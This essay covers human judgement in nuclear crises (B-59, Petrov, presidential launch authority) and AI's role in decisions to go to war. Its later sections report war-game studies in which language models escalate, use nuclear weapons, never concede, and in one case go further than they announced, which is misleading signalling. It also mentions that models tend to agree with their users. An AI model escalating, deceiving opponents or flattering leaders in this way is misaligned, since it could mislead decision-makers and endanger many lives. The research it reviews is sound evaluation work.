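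The witnesses agree on little beyond the outline of events. Peace News notes that, according to three officers from B-59, the order to prepare the torpedo came while the submarine was still submerged, and Savitsky then changed his mind and surfaced. It adds that he could not have fired without the consent of two other senior officers.

The National Security Archive (2022) places the critical moment later, after B-59 had surfaced at night. American planes flew 20 or 30 metres above it, firing their cannons past it and blinding the men on the tower with searchlights. Savitsky thought the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge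 of the torpedo.

Much of this account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine and described the events in an interview fifty years later. In his only known public statement, from 1997, Arkhipov did not mention his own part. He said that the captain could have dived by instinct and that, once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. He was angry about press reports of the incident, which he thought defamed the navy, so he had a reason to play the incident down.

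If the later version is right, Savitsky, who nearly fired, and Arkhipov, who stopped him, were both experienced submariners chosen by the same navy. Arkhipov was there because he was the brigade's chief of staff, and he could sail in only one of its four nuclear-armed boats. If Savitsky had got down the stairs first, the consent rule might still have stopped him, but Arkhipov would have had to judge from below, without having seen the signals.

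### The alarm of September 1983

Stanislav Petrov's case is better documented, and seems to have been less dangerous than its reputation suggests. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the centre that ran the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States and several more a few minutes later. His crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellites' visual images did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the system was new and had given false alarms before. A commission later found that the software had misinterpreted the sensors' signal in difficult lighting.

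Podvig thinks the usual account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain automatically, as others did with some regularity, and officers further up would probably have recognised it as false without him. There is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. Even if it had, the most that would have followed was the preliminary command, which did not launch anything. The leadership would then have waited for explosions, which would not have occurred.

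Two other incidents support this reading. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit ran a training exercise to impress a visiting party official, and the system reported a Chinese attack to every higher command centre. Headquarters called off the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. A similar mix-up followed in March 1979. No one started the launch procedure in either case, and no one had to act heroically to prevent a launch.

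A third incident is harder to interpret. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. Their response was excellent by the standard of "never", but some of them might also have dismissed a real order as a malfunction.

### How much depended on who was there?

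These cases do not show that human judgement is reliable. Suppose historians had found ten occasions on which an officer could have turned a false alarm into a launch, and no officer had done so. By the method used earlier for weapons tests, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that officers in this position make the wrong decision less than about 26% of the time. That calculation assumes the cases are independent and typical, but the known cases are neither. They come from memoirs and interviews, often decades later, and people are more likely to tell a story in which somebody prevented a disaster.

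The cases show that people can use knowledge that no one built into the system. Petrov could consider whether the United States would start a war with only a handful of missiles, which the satellite system could not do. Arkhipov could tell a warning from an attack. A machine acting on the satellite alarm alone might have treated it as an attack, and Savitsky might have fired the torpedo if he had followed his first reaction.

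But the outcome depended more on one man in the B-59 incident than in the 1983 one. In 1983 several levels of command could have corrected a mistake by Petrov, and the Soviet plan to wait for explosions gave them time to do it. On B-59 little besides Arkhipov, the rule on consent and a crowded stairway could prevent a mistaken launch. The torpedo was already in the crew's custody, Soviet weapons did not yet have coded locks, and the submarine was out of contact with Moscow. The lesson for designers of such systems is to give ordinary officers more time and information, because designers cannot count on an exceptional officer being present.

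### Why nobody can veto the president

American nuclear procedure requires at least two people at almost every level below the president. The president may consult the defence secretary and the generals, but does not need their consent to order a nuclear strike. The officers who receive the order check only that it came from the president, not whether the decision was wise.

One reason for this is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine in less. A 1975 report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If a second official had to agree and was asleep or dead, the missiles might never leave their silos. A critique written under President Carter accepted that a president could decide in a few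 minutes, but said that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

The other reason is civilian control. After 1945 American leaders worried more about a general starting a nuclear war than about a president doing so. Giving a general a veto would put an unelected officer above the elected president. Kennedy asked for procedures for launching an attack without consulting the Pentagon, according to the National Security Archive's *Presidential Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2018).

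The argument from speed applies only when missiles are already on their way. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would usually have time to get the agreement of the defence secretary and the attorney general. Even retaliation could often wait, because submarines at sea would survive the attack. Civilian control does not require a single decision-maker either, since the second person could be a cabinet member or a leader of Congress. Feaver lists proposals of this kind but warns that they raise constitutional questions and might have unforeseen effects. He recommends caution about any particular change and prefers measures that give the president and advisers more time.

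The remaining check is the duty to refuse an unlawful order. At the same Senate hearing, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, said that the military would not carry out an illegal nuclear order. When a senator asked what would happen if he told the president he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he did not know. The check is also weak at lower ranks. A launch crew receives a coded order and may not know the target or the reason for the attack, so it can hardly tell whether the order is clearly unlawful.

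In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked his instructors how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. Its position was understandable, because a crew that waits for an answer may not fire in time. But no one else in the chain has the job of answering the question. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, Hering's colleagues would have had to report him if he had started drinking heavily, and his commander could have removed him from duty the same day, but the program does not cover presidents.

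## Could a machine be trusted with the decision to go to war?

A launch officer has to pass tests and stay in a screening programme, while a president gets power over war and peace by winning an election. A machine could not be elected, and it isn't obvious what else would justify giving it that power. No government proposes to let a computer declare war, but software could come to make much of the decision without anyone openly delegating it.

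Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could be involved in a decision to go to war. In *automated self-defence*, a system responds on its own to an apparent attack, and its response starts the war. In the second, leaders still decide, but a decision-support system gives them predictions or recommendations. Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that this is speculation.

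### A clash in a strait and a strike on an airfield

Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with armed underwater drones. One drone drifts across a line that the other side claims, and the other side's drone fires a warning shot. A human captain would probably recognise the warning. The first drone's software classifies the shot as an attack, and the drone torpedoes the one that fired. The second navy's system traces the torpedo to a nearby ship and sinks the ship, killing 40 sailors. Both governments learn of the whole exchange at once, and each has data showing that its own system acted in self-defence.

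Erskine and Miller report that the legal scholar Ashley Deeks has imagined similar clashes, including one in which an autonomous system cannot interpret a warning shot. Her three scenarios involve a "Flawed System", a "Poisoned System" and a "Competitive AI System". She asks how careful a state must have been to escape legal responsibility for a war its machine started by mistake.

Two systems can escalate a conflict even if neither has a fault. Suppose each responds with one and a half times the force it has just met, to discourage another attack. After six responses, the force is about 11 times the original (1.5⁶), which takes two minutes at 20 seconds per response. A rule that each system must withdraw after returning fire once would prevent this.

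Governments could still stop after the first exchange of fire, particularly if it had destroyed only machines. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying he had learned that about 150 people would probably die. An automated system could have cancelled the strikes for that reason only if someone had decided beforehand how many deaths were acceptable in response to the loss of a drone.

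Decision support looks much more like ordinary government. Suppose a neighbouring country's army masses at the border and says it is holding an exercise. A system that analyses satellite images, intercepted messages and fuel deliveries estimates an 80% chance of invasion within three days, and recommends bombing the neighbour's airfields first. The prime minister consults her generals, whose staff have read the same assessment, and decides to order the strike, based almost entirely on what the system supplied.

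Erskine and Miller group the likely problems into four "complications", all of which could arise here. When states try to deter or reassure one another, they assume that people with human fears will interpret their signals, but a system might classify a conciliatory withdrawal as regrouping. The prime minister and her generals may defer to the system's estimate and lose practice at making their own. If parliament asks why the country is at war, the government may be unable to explain how the system produced the 80% estimate. The system may also change the organisation that uses it, for instance if the ministry stops employing people who know the neighbour's army well.

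A leader may also receive advice from several AI systems. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to use AI in their own ways. A president could receive several confident estimates that conflict. It might be worse if the estimates all agreed because they relied on the same data.

### What would it mean to decide well?

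A controller who directs air strikes is competent if the bombs hit the right target. Competence in deciding whether to fight is harder to define. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory with about 1,800 inhabitants. Britain sent a fleet and recovered them, in a war that killed about 900 people. Even with a perfect forecast of those deaths, Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, would have had to weigh the islanders' wishes, the value of discouraging other invasions and the lives of Argentine conscripts to decide whether to send the fleet. Reasonable people disagreed about how much weight each deserved.

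Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that users of a system that advises on war often cannot specify what they want beyond "the right advice", whereas users of cryptography know they want to send messages that the enemy cannot read. Engineers would have to turn "the right advice" into something measurable, and could settle political questions in the process without being asked to.

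Reliability is even harder to show. Suppose a government can strike now, which would kill 1,000 people, or wait and risk a later war that would kill 10,000. If it counts only lives, it should strike if the chance of the later war is above 10%. A system that estimates 15% when the true figure is 5% would recommend a war that the government should not fight. To detect an error of that size, testers would need several dozen comparable crises in which governments waited, because once a government strikes, nobody can observe whether the later war would have happened.

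Müller and colleagues conclude that a decision to start a war is unfalsifiable. This seems right about the decision as a whole but too strong about the claims behind it. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, an American base in the Pacific. They arranged a false report that Midway was short of water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that had been the main public justification for it. Testers could therefore measure how often a system is right about weapons and troop movements. That would be worth doing, but a good record on such questions would not show that the system could decide well when to fight.

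A machine's decision to go to war might be less influenced by bad motives than a person's, because a machine has no election to win or reputation for toughness to protect. But it could be built to serve the goals of a leader who does, and the people in a position to notice this would have to know what signs to look for.

The requirement to obey within the law is strange at this level, because the government itself gives the orders. The United Nations Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's authorisation. The international crime of aggression applies only to people who can control or direct what a state does, so soldiers can fight in an aggressive war without committing that crime. A system that advised the cabinet would be advising people who could commit it. Its developers could make it refuse to plan an obviously aggressive war, but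 they would have to decide whether it should accept the government's own account of the threat.

Accountability for a war depends heavily on records. The inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, led by John Chilcot, could draw on minutes and private notes, including one in which Tony Blair told President Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". Sarah Logan, whose work Erskine and Miller introduce, worries that AI could replace such documented deliberation and leave people unsure how the decision was made. Even a complete log of a system's calculations may not include the reasons that persuaded a prime minister. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body through which designated people would take responsibility for decisions that could not otherwise be attributed to anyone. This resembles the "blank check" responsibility that Champagne and Tonkens suggested for weapons, and would be just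 as hard to enforce.

### Who may start a war?

In the just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is morally permissible, going to war requires both a good reason and a decision by someone with *legitimate authority*. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, the general commanding in Korea, who had publicly pressed for a wider war against China. Even if MacArthur had understood the war better than Truman, he would have had no right to widen it. By the same reasoning, judging wars better than any president would not give a machine the right to start one.

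A legislature might try to give a machine the right to decide to go to war. Legislatures already let others decide when to use force. In September 2001 the US Congress authorised the president to use force against those he "determines" had carried out or aided the attacks of 11 September. A similar law could name a computer system instead of the president.

Much would depend on how much this law left for the machine to decide. Suppose it allowed the system to respond to a missile strike on the capital by firing at the launchers. The legislature would then have chosen war in that case and used the machine to detect the attack, much as Eisenhower authorised his commanders to act in stated emergencies. The law might be unwise, but the legislators could answer for their choice.

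A law that let the system judge whether a threat justified war would be very different. Its defenders could compare it to parliaments letting unelected central bankers set interest rates, but central bankers explain their decisions, governments can replace them, and they can usually reverse a bad decision at the next meeting. A parliament could switch off a machine that had wrongly chosen war, but the war would already have begun.

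Passing a law does not seem to be enough to make the delegation legitimate. If it were, a parliament could legitimately leave the decision to a lottery. Voters choose representatives to judge such questions, and I don't think representatives can fulfil that duty by giving the judgement away entirely. For centuries the just war tradition accepted the authority of kings, who answered to no voters, but those kings were sovereign, with no superior on earth. A machine that parliament could switch off would not be sovereign, so on the traditional view parliament would keep the authority and the blame for a bad war.

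### Can governments keep machines to tactics?

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the obvious compromise of letting machines handle tactical decisions and reserving strategic ones for people will do little to contain the strategic effects of automation. The "OODA loop" is John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Johnson puts most weight on orientation, in which people use culture, experience and context to understand what they observe, and he thinks machines lack this ability.

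Johnson argues that tactical decisions have strategic effects. States are so closely connected that a minor dispute can have large consequences, as in the strait. A junior commander under pressure to act quickly may change a system's settings, or launch a countermeasure that conflicts with political leaders' aims. Software also affects leaders' decisions by selecting the information that reaches them. He therefore expects automation to make human involvement more important throughout the chain of command.

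Part of Johnson's argument also applies to armies without AI. In the 1990s the American general Charles Krulak coined the phrase "strategic corporal" because a junior leader's conduct could have strategic consequences. Armies responded by training corporals and limiting what they could do, and they kept the distinction between tactics and strategy. Limits on machines could help in the same way, for example by keeping armed drones away from a rival's ships in peacetime. The argument shows that such limits will sometimes fail, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

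Parts of his account of AI are also out of date. He describes algorithms as static and isolated from their political context, but a language model can discuss an adversary's history and domestic politics. His point about missing data holds up better, because there are no records of nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed states. A system that advises on one has to learn from simulations, theory and history.

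### The case for a machine adviser

The best argument for using machines as advisers is that leaders have often badly misjudged wars. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. Argentina's military rulers did not expect Britain to fight for the Falklands. The Chilcot inquiry found that the British government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with more certainty than the evidence justified.

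An adviser that did not fear dismissal might have helped. Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, thinks decision-support systems could help commanders compare options, picture their consequences and compensate for fatigue. A system could also show a cabinet how often governments have expected a short war and got a long one.

These examples do not support the argument equally well, though. Stalin had the warnings and did not believe them, so another warning might have changed nothing. A system that used the same intelligence as the British government might have made the same mistake about Iraq. Language models also tend to agree with their users, which is a serious fault in an adviser meant mainly to contradict an overconfident leader.

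A government could reduce that problem by telling a system to argue against the war, and by recording its forecasts before the leader states a preference. Officials could then compare the forecasts with what happened. People would still make the decision, but they would hear a well-informed case against the war, which many cabinets have lacked.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models in charge of invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the study as finding that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over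 the course of a simulation, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with people. They recruited 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to an aircraft carrier's group and avoid escalation. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to choose a response after learning that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models simulated teams that faced the same choices.

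GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 matched 10 and GPT-4o matched 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers told it the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation.

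The simulated discussions were also poor. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the imaginary advisers, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A leader who used such a simulation to hear a range of opinions would have heard little disagreement.

Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only the model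 whose choice it had replaced.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column should be read cautiously because it represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice.

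No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, so an opponent might have learned to trust its signals. When the stakes were higher, it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its moves, which would have misled that opponent badly.

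Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline, mostly through restraint, and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among those twelve games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Similarly, the conduct of the soldiers in Iraq worsened with combat. A model that passes its tests in calm conditions may behave differently when it is about to lose.

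### The same model in a different test

Later work makes these numbers harder to interpret. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation. The models answered multiple-choice questions as advisers to a named country and did not play against an opponent. In the escalation scenarios, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers were threats, since every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

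GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Repetition explains some of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance per turn adds up to about 28% over 16 turns. The rest presumably comes from the design. Payne's models faced an opponent who might strike first, and they played leaders with assigned personalities, some of whom were told that "this opportunity may not come again". Every game also had a winner, so models seem to have received no credit for a compromise in which both countries survived.

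The models also answered the benchmark inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked only once might not know that the next answer could be different. Staff could at least reveal this uncertainty by asking the model many times and reporting the spread of answers.

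The answers also depended on which country was asking. The share of nuclear options, averaged over the models, was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the advice may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear doctrines.

Simulated play therefore cannot show how often a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. Nobody can check the simulations against real nuclear wars, and neither of the 2026 studies included human players for comparison. Human war games have similar limits, since experts also know that nobody will die. Simulations can still show that a model is inconsistent, or that it stops being restrained when given a deadline. One such result is enough to reject a claim that the model is always restrained. But good behaviour in every simulation would not show that a model was safe, particularly since newer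 models may behave differently from those tested.

Researchers also disagree about whether the models deliberate. Payne credits them with sophisticated reasoning about their opponents' beliefs, while Erskine and Miller hold that such systems only imitate deliberation and may tempt leaders to give up responsibility. A prime minister can use a system's forecasts without settling this dispute, because she can check how accurate they have been. The dispute matters more if she treats the system's recommendation as a considered moral judgement.

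Senior officers would be among the first to work with AI advice on going to war. Lushenko's 2023 survey found officers who would approve weapons they did not trust. He later surveyed an elite sample from the US military about trust in AI for strategic decisions, and Erskine and Miller describe that study as the first experimental evidence on how a system's features affect such trust. Surveys like this can show which features reassure officers, but not whether the systems deserve their trust. Officers can use hundreds of exercises to learn when a tactical system deserves trust, but hardly any will see enough decisions about war to learn the same about a strategic adviser.

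### What have governments promised?

Governments have committed most clearly to human control in the case of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had said in some form that humans would stay in control.

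The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American policy from 2022, which the Pentagon repeated in 2024, goes further by requiring human involvement in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the policy to early warning and intelligence, the kind of work Petrov was doing when he judged the satellite alarm false. But a duty officer who forwards a computer's assessment without being able to check it might still satisfy the policy.

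Congress has put part of this into law. The defence act it passed in December 2024 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

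None of these commitments comes with inspections, and it is hard to see how inspectors could verify them. A foreign government could not easily find out what software a president's advisers had consulted, or whether a back-up launch system had an automatic mode. The commitments may hold mainly because leaders do not want to give up the power. Even a government that wanted guaranteed retaliation could get much of that assurance from submarines at sea, without handing the decision to a computer.

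There are hardly any equivalent promises about wars that begin without nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller call this a "blind spot" in regulation, because governments have concentrated on weapons used during a war. They see a modest improvement in a non-binding document that 61 states supported at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It acknowledges that military AI could lead to miscalculation and make conflict more likely. Two nuclear-armed states could keep every promise they have made about nuclear weapons and still let their drones start a war in the strait.
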